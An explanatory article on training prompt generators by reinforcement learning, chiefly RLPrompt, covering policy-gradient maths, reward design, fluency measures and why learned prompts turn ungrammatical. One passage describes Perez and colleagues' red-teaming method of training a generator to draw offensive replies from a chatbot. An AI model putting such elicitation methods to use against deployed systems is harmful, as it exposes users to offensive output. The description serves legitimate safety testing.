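# Reinforcement learning of discrete prompts, and why the prompts become ungrammatical or repetitive

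## How is a model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts?

A prompt is text given to a language model to steer its output. Small changes in wording can considerably affect the quality of that output, so researchers have looked for ways to find good prompts automatically. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Here the system is a language model, its actions are words, and the reward depends on how a second language model responds to the finished prompt. This method raises scores, but many of the prompts it finds are ungrammatical, and a generator that should produce a wide range of prompts often produces variations on a single one.

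Researchers use the method for two jobs. In task prompting, they want a prompt that makes the second model do something well, such as sorting reviews or rewriting sentences. In red teaming, they search for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that its developers can fix the faults. The training loop is nearly the same in both, but the reward measures different things.

### The generator, the target and the reward

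Suppose someone wants a five-word prompt that makes a language model sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked on this task, among others, in *RLPROMPT*. Their target model, the one that does the sorting, is RoBERTa-large, which fills in blanks in text. They give it a review, then the prompt, then a blank, and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" for the blank. If "great" is more probable, the review is classed as favourable, and otherwise as unfavourable. The target model's weights never change.

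A separate model, called the prompt generator (or the policy, in the reinforcement learning literature), writes the five words. Deng and colleagues built theirs from distilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million weights. They also froze this model, and inserted into it a small network of about 3.1 million weights that training adjusts. The generator picks the prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it.

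The reward is computed from the target's output on labelled reviews, here 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable. Rewarding only the probability that the target gives to the right label may lead the generator to prompts that push the target towards one verdict whatever the review says. Deng and colleagues therefore used the gap between the probability of the right label and that of the best wrong one. They multiplied this gap by 200 when the verdict was correct and by 180 when it was wrong, then averaged the results over the 32 reviews. For example, a favourable review scores 100 if the target gives "great" a probability of 0.7 and "terrible" 0.2, and −90 if those probabilities are swapped.

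One effective prompt, "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute", gets 92.7% of the test reviews right, compared with 82.8% for the handwritten "It was". Deng and colleagues assembled the first prompt by hand from words that appeared often in the prompts the generator had learned.

### Why ordinary gradient descent does not apply

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each weight moved a tiny amount, then moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Words in a prompt can't be adjusted this way because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "very" to "really", which means the error has no slope with respect to the prompt. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts.

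One alternative is to optimise a "soft prompt", a list of numerical vectors fed directly into the target model in place of words. Gradient descent works well on these vectors, but people cannot read them, and they do not transfer to a different model. Soft prompts also require access to the target's internals, and owners of commercial models often provide only an interface that accepts text and returns text or probabilities.

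Reinforcement learning avoids both obstacles by adjusting the probability that the generator picks each word. This probability is continuous, so training can, for example, raise the probability of "very" from 0.20 to 0.21, even though the word itself cannot change slightly. The only thing training needs from the target is an output to score.

### The update rule

Write z for a whole prompt, π(z) for the probability that the generator writes it, and R(z) for its reward. π(z) is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training tries to maximise the average reward,

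J = E[R(z)] = Σ π(z) R(z),

where the sum runs over every possible prompt. Now differentiate with respect to the generator's weights. R(z) does not depend on them, because the target is frozen and the reward is a fixed function of its output, so

∇J = Σ R(z) ∇π(z).

This sum is far too long to compute. The identity ∇π(z) = π(z) ∇ log π(z), which is just the chain rule for the logarithm, turns it back into an average over prompts that the generator itself writes:

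∇J = Σ π(z) R(z) ∇ log π(z) = E[R(z) ∇ log π(z)].

The training algorithm estimates the gradient of the average reward by sampling. It draws some prompts, scores them, and for each one moves the weights in the direction that makes that prompt more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. This estimate is called the score-function gradient. REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy gradient methods used here, follows it directly.

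In practice everyone subtracts a baseline b, usually some estimate of the typical reward:

∇J = E[(R(z) − b) ∇ log π(z)].

Subtracting the baseline b does not change the average gradient. The extra term is b times E[∇ log π(z)], which equals b times Σ ∇π(z). Since probabilities add up to one, that sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. For this to hold, b must not depend on the particular prompt whose reward it is subtracted from, as Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The baseline does change the noise in the estimate.

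Suppose the generator chooses among four prompts, each with probability 25%. Each prompt has one adjustable score, a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities, and the step size is 1. The generator draws a prompt that receives a reward of 0.9, against a baseline of 0.6. The difference, +0.3, is the prompt's advantage, and the update raises its probability from 25% to 31%. If the reward had been 0.3, the advantage would have been −0.3 and the probability would have fallen to 20%. Without a baseline, a reward of 0.9 would have raised the probability to 45%, and a reward of 0.3 would have raised it to 31%, even though that prompt is worse than average. Over enough draws such mistakes cancel, because better prompts rise by more. A real training run sees only a small sample of prompts at each step (16 in the film-review experiment), so this noise affects its updates.

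The baseline of 0.6 can be the mean reward of the batch, for example when four sampled prompts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Strictly speaking, this breaks the condition, because the mean includes the reward of the prompt being evaluated. Averaging only the other three rewards avoids this, and gives the best prompt a baseline of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.4. Han and Hu show that the two methods differ only by a constant factor (here three quarters), which can be absorbed into the step size.

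The model receives a reward only after it finishes the whole prompt, which makes learning harder in two ways. First, *ARCA* (2026) notes that the standard update gives every token in the text the same advantage. If only one word of five raised the reward, the other four still get the same +0.3, and only repeated sampling in other combinations can show which word mattered. Second, *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy gradient run from scratch will probably fail, because most of the early samples are gibberish with zero reward. When every prompt in a batch gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. This is one reason prompt generators nearly always start from a language model that can already write.

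### Actor-critic methods, PPO, GRPO and soft Q-learning

The algorithms with names are mostly different answers to the questions of where the baseline comes from and how far one update may go.

Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from any partial text, and use that prediction as the baseline. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, explain that a baseline is needed because a reward of 10 is excellent where the usual reward is zero or one, but poor where it is 100. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) generally keeps the critic and limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in the direction indicated by its advantage, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops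 the critic. It samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Because of that division, a tiny lead in reward can affect training as strongly as a large one. The best prompt gets a normalised advantage of 1.16 whether the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.603, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.597. Deng and colleagues used the same rescaling in the film-review experiment, normalising rewards across the prompts in a batch to steady the training.

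The algorithm they used, soft Q-learning, treats the raw number that the generator computes for each candidate token as a prediction of the reward that token will lead to, and trains these predictions to be consistent with the rewards it receives. It also adds an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of token random. Guo and colleagues adapted it to text because each update affects every token in the vocabulary, while ordinary Q-learning adjusts only the token the generator picked.

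Soft Q-learning is closely related to policy gradients. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) proved in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that, when the objective includes such an entropy term, the gradient of the soft Q-learning loss is the sum of the policy gradient and a term that fits the baseline. An explanation of odd prompts based on the objective therefore applies to both families of methods, though one based on the details of a particular update rule may not.

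### What the formula leaves out

The wording of the prompt enters the update through two terms, log π(z) and R(z). The first only determines which weights to change to make that prompt more likely. The second depends on the wording only through the target model's output, which the reward scores. Two prompts that lead to the same output therefore earn the same reward, even if one is a polite English sentence and the other is garbled. The update has no term for grammar, meaning, or how often the generator has already written the same prompt. We call this reward-only training. A generator that starts from a pretrained language model samples mostly fluent text at first, which gives fluent prompts an early advantage, but nothing in the formula preserves that advantage once a garbled prompt scores higher.

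Some real systems are more elaborate. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to write questions that draw offensive replies from a chatbot, and their classifier took both the question and the reply as input. They also set the reward to −3 for any text without a question mark, which is a large penalty given that a reply the classifier rates 95% likely to be offensive earns only about +3. Text can contain a question mark without being a sensible question, so they relied on a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator drifts from its starting point, to keep the questions natural.

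### Measuring fluency and variety

Papers in this area often use five measures. Perplexity is the usual proxy for fluency. Entropy and KL divergence describe the generator's probabilities, and Self-BLEU and embedding distance compare finished texts.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The exponential of a language model's average negative log-probability per token | Five tokens with probability 1/20 each give a perplexity of 20; at 1/50,000 each, 50,000 |
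| Entropy | −Σ π(z) log π(z), the spread of the generator's probability | Four prompts at 25% each give 1.39; one at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17 |
| KL divergence | Σ π(z) log [π(z)/π_ref(z)], the generator's departure from a fixed reference model π_ref | If the reference puts 25% on each of four prompts and the generator puts 97% on one and 1% on each of the others, the divergence is 1.22 |
| Self-BLEU | The overlap of word sequences between each text in a set and the others; lower means more varied | "What is your favourite film?" and "What is your favourite song?" share a run of four words, so they score high |
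| Embedding distance | The distance between the vectors that a model computes for two texts | "What is your favourite film?" and "Which movie do you like best?" share almost no words but should lie close together |

The entropy and KL divergence are related by 1.39 − 0.17 = 1.22. Schulman and colleagues remark that a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a constant when the reference gives every prompt the same probability. If the reference is a language model, the penalty also moves the generator back towards ordinary text, which an entropy bonus does not do.

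These measures only approximate what people care about. Perplexity depends on the model that computes it, and it can be high for a correct sentence full of rare names and low for a dull, repeated phrase. Entropy counts a thousand trivial rewordings of a prompt as a thousand different prompts. Self-BLEU catches many of these rewordings but misses paraphrases, and embedding distance is only as good as the model that produces the embeddings. Perez and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, taking for each question its highest overlap with any of 1,000 others. They used embeddings separately to see what the failures had in common, averaging the word vectors in each question that had drawn an offensive reply and sorting those questions into 100 clusters.

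### Why anyone wants readable prompts

One reason Deng and colleagues give to hesitate before using a garbled prompt that scores higher is that fluent prompts can be interpreted and offer some insight into what makes a useful instruction. A developer who can read a prompt can guess where it will fail and notice if it asks for something slightly different from what was intended, but if the prompt is a string of fragments, the developer can only keep testing it.

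The other reason, which seems more important, comes from red teaming. Perez and colleagues wanted test cases in well-formed natural language so that the failures they found would represent failures users may encounter. A nonsense string that breaks a chatbot does reveal a fault, and a determined attacker might well use one. But it is poor evidence of how the chatbot will respond to an ordinary question, and fixing the response to that string may not fix any failure that users would encounter.

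## What do the prompts look like when only the task score is rewarded?

Deng and colleagues tested their method, RLPrompt, on eleven classification tasks, including sorting film reviews, and on two tasks in which the target model rewrote sentences in a different style. Most of the resulting prompts are not intelligible English, but on average they did better than the handwritten prompts used for comparison. The target models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, are tiny by current standards, but the 2022 experiments are an early and unusually well-documented case of reward-only training.

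### How RLPrompt finds a prompt

At each step, the frozen distilGPT-2 turns the prompt so far into 768 numbers, which it would normally convert into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The small trained network changes these numbers before that conversion. It expands them to 2,048 and reduces them to 768 again, which takes 3.1 million weights. This changes which token comes next, and nothing prevents the network from favouring tokens that distilGPT-2 alone would rank near the bottom.

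In the classification tasks, the generator's only input is the placeholder word "classification", so it produces one prompt for the whole task rather than one per review. During training, it samples each token from the 256 most probable candidates. Each batch contains 16 prompts, and training lasts 6,000 batches for two-token prompts and 12,000 for five-token prompts. A five-token run therefore tests at most 192,000 of about 3 × 10²³ possible prompts, and takes about four hours on one graphics card when RoBERTa-large is the target.

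To get a prompt from the generator, Deng and colleagues took the most probable token at each position instead of sampling. They checked accuracy every ten steps on a second small set of labelled examples, and reported the average test accuracy of the three prompts that did best on that set. Both the training and this selection were based only on the score.

Each task needs only one good prompt, so a generator can succeed even if it ends up writing the same one every time. Repetition across prompts is a problem only when the goal is to produce many different prompts, as in red teaming.

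### Two repairs to the reward

A change to the prompt affects the score only through the target model, and Deng and colleagues describe the resulting reward as extremely unstable. They changed the reward in two ways to stabilize it, neither of which concerns the prompt's wording.

In the main rewriting task, the target model receives a restaurant review such as "The food is disgusting" and should return something like "The food is delicious". The reward adds a score for keeping the content to a score for reaching the new sentiment. Some sentences are much easier to rewrite than others, which can hide the differences between prompts. Each batch contains two sentences, with four prompts tried on each. Suppose four prompts score 90, 86, 84 and 80 on an easy sentence, and the other four score 40, 36, 34 and 30 on a hard one. The batch average is 60, so every prompt tried on the easy sentence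 looks good and every prompt tried on the hard one looks bad.

Deng and colleagues therefore converted the rewards to z-scores separately for each sentence, the same rescaling that GRPO applies to each group of outputs. The prompts that earned 90 and 40 now both get +1.39, because each was the best of its four. In a comparison of five training runs with this step and five without it, the runs with it reached higher rewards and varied less. Without it, training broke down so easily under the original settings that Deng and colleagues had to retune the reward scale. The prompts they report come from the stabilised version, so the odd wording is unlikely to be just a result of failed training.

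The other repair, the piecewise reward with weights of 200 and 180, guards against a prompt that forces one class on every input. A simpler reward, the probability of the right label, can fail to do this. Suppose prompt A makes the target give "great" a probability of 0.90 and "terrible" 0.05, whatever the review says. Prompt B gets every review right but with little confidence, giving the right label 0.30 and the wrong one 0.10. Over an equal mix of favourable and unfavourable reviews, the simpler reward averages 0.475 for A and 0.30 for B, so training would move towards A, which is useless as a classifier. Under the piecewise reward, A gets 170 on favourable reviews and −153 on unfavourable ones, for an average of 8.5, while B gets 40 on every review.

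Most of the protection in this example comes from subtracting the wrong label's probability, since A would average zero with equal weights. Deng and colleagues tested the piecewise reward on film reviews and news articles, using a smaller target and five runs for each version, and found that it led to strong prompts more consistently. The piecewise reward removes a shortcut that lowers accuracy, but it doesn't discourage garbled wording, because garbled wording doesn't lower accuracy.

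### How well the prompts work

The main comparison covers seven classification tasks, six on the sentiment of reviews and one on the topic of news articles. All seven use RoBERTa-large as the target model and have 16 labelled examples per class.

| Method | How it arrives at a prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | A person writes it | 68.6% |
| GrIPS | Edits a written instruction and keeps what helps | 69.4% |
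| AutoPrompt | Swaps tokens, guided by the target's gradients | 56.7% |
| Black-box tuning | Adjusts 50 soft tokens alongside ordinary text | 74.7% |
| RLPrompt, two tokens | Reinforcement learning | 74.4% |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | Reinforcement learning | 75.8% |

Learned discrete prompts outperform handwritten ones by more on some tasks than on others. On film reviews, five learned tokens reach 92.5% accuracy, against 82.8% for the handwritten prompt. On news articles, the figures are 80.2% and 76.9%, and two learned tokens do no better than the handwritten prompt. The average lead over black-box tuning is only 1.1 points, and black-box tuning is more accurate on news.

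Deng and colleagues tried four more tasks, such as deciding what type of answer a question calls for. The five-token prompts averaged 68.0% on these tasks, compared with 40.2% for prompts the researchers wrote by hand. Fine-tuning, which adjusts all of RoBERTa's weights, reached 84.1%, so the learned prompts are far from the best RoBERTa can do.

### What the prompts look like

| Task | Two tokens | Five tokens |
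|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | VERY Absolutely | AgentMediaGradeOfficials Grade |
| Product reviews | ITNESSALLY | absoluteliterally absolute downright downright |
| Reviews, one to five stars | =-=- Totally | imalimalimalivable Totally |
| News topics | Reviewer Information | StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory |
| Question types | DeveloperTermin | BufferHttpRuntimeRunnerostics |

Some words run together because the vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and the generator chooses between them by score alone. Several prompts also repeat words or fragments. One contains "downright" twice, and another contains "imal" three times. Repetition within a prompt is different from a generator that keeps producing the same prompt.

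The prompts for rewriting text are no more readable. "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" turns negative reviews into positive ones, and "Verb Effect verb Effect verb" turns Shakespeare's English into modern English.

Yet Deng and colleagues noticed that the same kinds of word kept appearing for the same kind of task, and called them "strong words". For sentiment they include "Absolutely", "Totally", "downright", "VERY" and "Really", and for news "Reports", "Staff", "Stories" and "Information". The sentiment words make sense because the prompt sits between the review and the blank, and an emphatic word is a reasonable lead-in to a verdict, as in "Absolutely great".

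The hand-assembled film-review prompt, "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute", came from this list. With RoBERTa-large, "Absolutely" alone reaches 91.7%, one point below the longer prompt and 8.9 points above "It was". With GPT-2-large, the longer prompt does much worse than the single word, at 73.8% against 87.8%. Writing "Absolutely" twice instead of once lowers the accuracy of both models. These few combinations were picked by hand, so they don't establish a rule about length, but they do show that a single readable word found by training can provide most of the gain on this task.

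Other prompts can't be interpreted this way. RoBERTa-large classifies about 80% of news articles correctly with a string of word endings that begins "imentaries", and 81.0% with "Reviewer Stories", a prompt assembled from strong words. The two prompts earn nearly the same reward, although a person would find "Reviewer Stories" suggestive and the string of word endings meaningless.

The garbled prompts also work on models other than the one used to train them. Deng and colleagues found that two-token prompts learned on a small model did about as well or better on a larger one, but prompts learned on a large model were much less accurate on smaller ones. Prompts also transferred between RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues text from left to right. At least part of their effect must therefore come from something the models share. Deng and colleagues conclude that prompting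 may not follow human language patterns, though the strong words in the prompts suggest that it sometimes does.

### What happens when the prompts have to be fluent

Training might produce a garbled prompt only because it failed to find a readable one that works equally well. To test how fluency affects the score, Deng and colleagues repeated the restaurant-review experiment but limited the generator at each position to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 rated most probable after the preceding ones. The reward and the rest of the training stayed the same, and both versions used GPT-2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights, as the target model.

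They scored the rewritten sentences from 0 to 100 on whether they kept their content, had the intended sentiment, and passed a grammar classifier. The joint score multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the results over sentences, so a rewrite has to do well on all three.

| | No prompt | Handwritten, average of three | RLPrompt | RLPrompt with fluency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
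| Perplexity of the prompt | n/a | not reported | about 254,000 | 82.1 |
| Content kept | 37.4 | 64.2 | 72.1 | 52.4 |
| Sentiment | 94.8 | 91.5 | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| Fluency of the output | 97.6 | 93.2 | 89.5 | 94.6 |
| Joint score | 33.6 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 46.7 |

The learned prompts have a perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257, about a fifth of that. GPT-2 can do worse than uniform guessing because it concentrates its probability on plausible continuations, which leaves most other tokens with far less than an equal share. Random tokens would typically score above 50,257 for the same reason, so the prompts are about as improbable as random strings and much less probable than ordinary bad English. The 254,000 is only a rough figure, since its standard deviation is 238,000.

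Random strings do not work as prompts, however. Five tokens picked at random gave a joint score of 34.7, barely above the 33.6 for no prompt. Reinforcement learning found particular strings that help, among a huge number that look just as garbled but don't.

The fluency limit lowered the perplexity to 82.1 and produced prompts such as "I love my life (", for making a review positive, and "I don't like having", for making one negative. It also reduced the improvement in joint score over using no prompt from 27.8 points to 13.1.

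All of that loss comes from the content score, which fell from 72.1 to 52.4 while the other two rose. The fluent prompts seem to set a mood without indicating that the review should be rewritten. After "I love my life (", GPT-2-xl readily writes a cheerful, grammatical sentence, but it often has little to do with the original review. The garbled prompts contain many words about comparison and change ("contrasts", "Changed", "differed", "Compare"), which may signal that the second sentence should be a variant of the first. This is a guess based on six prompts, and Deng and colleagues did not test it.

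The sentiment score is a poor measure of the prompts, because it is already 94.8 without one. For every method, Deng and colleagues generated 32 candidate sentences and kept the one with the highest reward, and at least one of the 32 usually has the right sentiment. So a prompt can help mainly by preserving the content. The evaluation measures content with the same metric that training rewarded, which could bias the result. But BLEU, a separate measure of word overlap with human-written rewrites, also falls, from 24.2 for the unrestricted prompts to about 12.5 for the fluent ones.

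### Garbled prompts, readable outputs

In these experiments, the target's outputs are mostly good English even when the prompts are garbled, although the reward doesn't measure the fluency of either. The grammar classifier gave the outputs 89.5 with garbled prompts and 93.2 with handwritten ones. The difference was even smaller when five graduate students rated the outputs from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.80 and 4.86, though their agreement with one another was only fair.

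The outputs probably stay fluent because the target's weights never change. GPT-2-xl had already learned to write ordinary sentences before the experiment, and a strange prompt shifts which sentences it writes without destroying that ability. Deng and colleagues also tested DiRR, a system that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of GPT-2 itself. It kept more of the content, at 78.8, but its outputs scored only 75.6 for fluency. Freezing the target does not keep the prompt grammatical, because training still changes the generator that writes the prompt.

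Checking the outputs therefore will not reveal the problem. Someone who read only the rewritten reviews would have no reason to suspect that they came from the prompt "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

### How far the fluency test reaches

One of the handwritten prompts in the table is perfectly clear and scores about as well as the garbled learned ones. It puts the review in quotation marks and continues with "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive" (or "negative"). Its joint score is 62.3, slightly above the 61.4 average for RLPrompt and within the noise of the best learned prompt, at 62.8. The other two handwritten prompts scored 50.5 and 47.4, which lowers the handwritten average to 53.4. Reinforcement learning produced good prompts more reliably, since all three of its prompts scored between 58.9 and 62.8, and only one of the three handwritten prompts did.

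The learned prompts could not have taken the same form, because they were only five tokens long. Few clear requests to rewrite a sentence are that short, but five loosely related words can still push the target model toward useful output. The fluent prompts' low score may therefore reflect the length limit as much as any real conflict between fluency and performance. Deng and colleagues did not vary the prompt length in this experiment.

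The restriction was also severe. With 20 choices at each of five positions, it allows only 3.2 million prompts. It excludes many grammatical ones, because a sensible word may easily rank 50th or 200th on GPT-2's list, especially at the start of a text, where almost anything can follow. A milder limit, or a penalty that lets the generator use an unlikely word when the gain in task reward outweighs the penalty, might have reduced the task score less. This was the only fluency constraint tested, and it was tested on one task and one target.

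The target models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, learned to predict text and had no training in following instructions. On the four additional classification tasks, Deng and colleagues also gave RoBERTa-large full written instructions that described the task and its labels. Average accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 40.2% for terse handwritten prompts such as "This is". On sorting encyclopedia entries by subject, accuracy was 15.9% with the instructions and 59.2% with the terse prompt. When clear descriptions of the task lower the target's score, a search guided by that score is unlikely to move towards them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tried larger models such as GPT-3. Size may matter, since in their results handwritten prompts did worse than learned ones on the smallest GPT-2 models but compared more favourably on the largest. Later prompt optimisers work with targets that do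 follow instructions, which changes what a high-scoring prompt can look like.

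## Why is the highest-scoring prompt so often ungrammatical?

Almost every string of tokens is ungrammatical, so a search that covered nearly all strings would probably find that the best one is ungrammatical too. No training run comes close to covering that many, so a fuller explanation also has to consider how target models respond to single tokens, how long the prompts are, and which strings the generator samples.

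### The counting argument

About 3.2 × 10²³ five-token prompts are possible, and the fluency limit that Deng and colleagues tried allows only 3.2 million of them, or about one in 10¹⁷. If fluency were unrelated to score, and each prompt's score were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the highest-scoring prompt would have about a one in 10¹⁷ chance of being fluent.

A fluent prompt could still score highest if fluent prompts were much better on average. The highest of n draws is expected to be at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This bound is 10.4 for all five-token prompts and 5.5 for the fluent ones, and more exact values are 10.1 and 5.1. The average fluent prompt would therefore have to score about 5 standard deviations above the average garbled one for the best of each kind to score equally. It would then beat all but about one in 3.5 million garbled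 prompts.

### How many prompts a run tries

| Prompts | Number | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five-token prompts | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10.1 |
| Prompts within the fluency limit | 3.2 million | 5.1 |
| Samples in a five-token classification run | 192,000 | 4.5 |
| Samples in a rewriting run | 48,000 to 96,000 | 4.2 to 4.4 |

The last two rows treat the samples as blind, independent draws. The rewriting runs tried eight prompts per batch for 6,000 or 12,000 batches, so even the longest run tried at most 3% of the number of prompts that the fluency limit allows.

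Once the number of draws is fixed, the size of the pool hardly matters. The best of 96,000 randomly drawn prompts should score about 4.4 standard deviations above the pool's mean, whether the pool contains all possible strings or only the fluent ones. The fact that nonsense strings far outnumber fluent ones therefore explains why a blind search turns up nonsense, but not why the fluent prompts scored so much lower in the restaurant-review experiment, where both versions of the generator trained with the same routine.

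Unlike a blind search, reinforcement learning uses the scores of earlier prompts to choose later ones, so a different version of the argument may apply to it. Suppose each token adds an independent amount to the score. The search then only has to find a good token for each of five positions, and every sampled prompt provides evidence about five tokens. Under the same normal assumption, the best prompt would be about 9.4 standard deviations above the mean with the full vocabulary, and about 4.2 with 20 choices per position. The fluency limit would then lower the best score even with equal numbers of samples, but only because it leaves fewer tokens to choose from at each position. Limiting the generator to 20 arbitrary tokens per position would lower it just as much.

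Real prompts don't follow this model exactly, because the contributions of tokens don't simply add up. For example, "Absolutely" works well in the film-review task, but writing it twice lowers accuracy.

### Random tokens and random English

The closest thing to a direct test is *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which studied separators, short texts placed between an input and the model's answer. The researchers drew 160 separators at random from the vocabulary and got another 160 by letting a language model write freely. The model produced ordinary English phrases unrelated to the task, such as "To view this" and "In December, I". From each set, the researchers kept the separator that did best on 64 labelled examples, then tested it on new examples.

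With equal numbers of draws, fluency made almost no difference. Across nine classification tasks and a range of models, the best random strings and the best English phrases differed by only 0.5% in relative terms. The random strings beat the handwritten separator "Answer:" by 10%, and the English phrases beat it by 12%. Showing the language model three examples from the task first, so that its phrases could be relevant, improved on random strings by only 0.9%.

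Lu and colleagues also counted how many of the separators beat "Answer:" on sorting news articles by topic.

| Target model | Random tokens that beat "Answer:" | English phrases that beat "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 37.1% | 20.4% |
| GPT-2-xl | 70.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.4% | 14.6% |

On this task, random tokens did better with all four models. One possible reason is that a phrase like "To view this" has likely continuations of its own, which don't include the name of a news topic. Random tokens may interfere less, though Lu and colleagues did not test this. "Answer:" is also a weak baseline here, with only 46.5% accuracy on GPT-2-xl.

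The experiment shows that coherence alone does little to improve classification. It provides weaker evidence about clear instructions, because a language model writing freely will almost never produce them.

### What the target responds to

A garbled prompt can work well if its effect comes mostly from individual tokens and it contains the right ones. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined which tokens mattered in garbled prompts. They recorded how Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, continued passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that made it write exactly the same continuations. Their search used the model's gradients rather than reinforcement learning to suggest token swaps, but it also had no term for fluency. It produced 208 usable strings.

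The researchers first deleted every token they could without changing the continuation. About 73% of the strings could be shortened, by 2.6 tokens on average, so roughly a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. The last token could rarely be deleted. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair joining the last token to the start of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

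Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Some tokens were fillers, which couldn't be removed but could be replaced with hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others accepted only a few substitutes, usually with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". One string contained "Phoenix" and led the model to write about the largest city in Arizona. When they changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto", the model wrote about the largest city in Canada.

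The order of the tokens in these strings still matters, though. Shuffling every token except the last produced continuations that barely overlapped with the originals, with an average BLEU score of 0.06 out of 1. Some of this difference may arise because shuffling splits words that span several tokens.

Ordinary text gave a similar result. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. They could most often remove common function words and punctuation, and what remained often read like a telegram. Much of what makes a sentence grammatical therefore had no effect on what the model wrote next, so a search that rewards only the output does not reward keeping it.

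Only some of RLPrompt's prompts fit this account. Most of the learned review prompts end in an emphatic word, right before the blank. In the news task the blank comes before the prompt, and two of the learned prompts begin with "Reviewer" and "Staff", which go well after "Sports" or "Business". But the string of word endings that starts with "imentaries" has no such link to the blank.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) examined what happens inside the target model, using factual recall tests on two of Meta's open OPT language models. To find out which continent a place is on, a person might write the name of the place followed by "belongs to the continent of". A gradient search produced "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which works better. The word "Antarctica" shows what kind of answer is wanted, though it may also make "Antarctica" a more likely answer.

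On the smaller model, garbled prompts produced the right answer 43.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human prompts. The garbled prompts had an average perplexity of about 40,900, and the human prompts about 600. The two kinds of prompt also activated different units in the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was at least 33 between prompts of the same kind and at most 26 between prompts of different kinds. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text, but they acknowledge that they have not explained why such text works better.

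*Talking Nonsense* (2024) likewise found that nonsense prompts form separate clusters in the models' internal representations. It also found tokens with obvious associations, such as "wiki" in prompts that make a model produce Wikipedia text.

Garbled text could have a separate pathway even though deleting or replacing tokens has similar effects in garbled and ordinary text. The evidence for a separate pathway concerns which units are active, whereas the deletion and replacement tests measure which tokens affect the output. Different units could produce a similar dependence on a few tokens.

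### Garbled text that carries meaning

More recent work shows that text can look like noise to a person and still carry usable content for a model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), researchers searched for garbled versions of sentences that several models could translate back into the originals. Models fine-tuned on garbled instructions performed about as well as models fine-tuned on natural ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a way of rewriting text for models alone. The rewritten text was much harder for several language models to predict than either the original or a plain summary, although the rewriting is meant to preserve the original meaning.

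These results help explain why garbled prompts can work, but not why they would score higher than grammatical ones. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) provides evidence that garbling can help. The researchers started with clear worked examples of a task and used an evolutionary search to choose which tokens to delete. The remaining text looked incoherent, yet it improved performance on a range of tasks, and on several it matched or beat leading methods for automatic prompt optimisation.

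This search never added random tokens, so the huge number of random strings cannot explain its result. A weaker version of the counting argument still applies, because most ways of deleting words from a sentence make it ungrammatical. But the search could have kept the original wording, which scored lower than the shortened versions.

### Too few slots, or too many

RLPrompt fixes the length of the prompt before training, which can make the wording odd when the prompt is short. In a five-token prompt, a function word such as "of" takes a place that could hold a word with a useful association. People use function words to fit words like "Staff" and "Advisory" into sentences, but five tokens leave little room for them.

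But shortness can't be the whole explanation. Kervadec and colleagues gave their garbled prompts five tokens, the average length of the human prompts, and the human prompts still scored 14 to 17 points lower. The comparison favours the garbled prompts, because only they had been optimised, by a search that used up to 1,000 examples per task. A fairer comparison would run an equally long search among readable five-token prompts.

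If a prompt is longer than it needs to be, the extra tokens are useless. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that allowing more than ten tokens only added such filler, while fewer than ten were usually not enough to reproduce the continuation.

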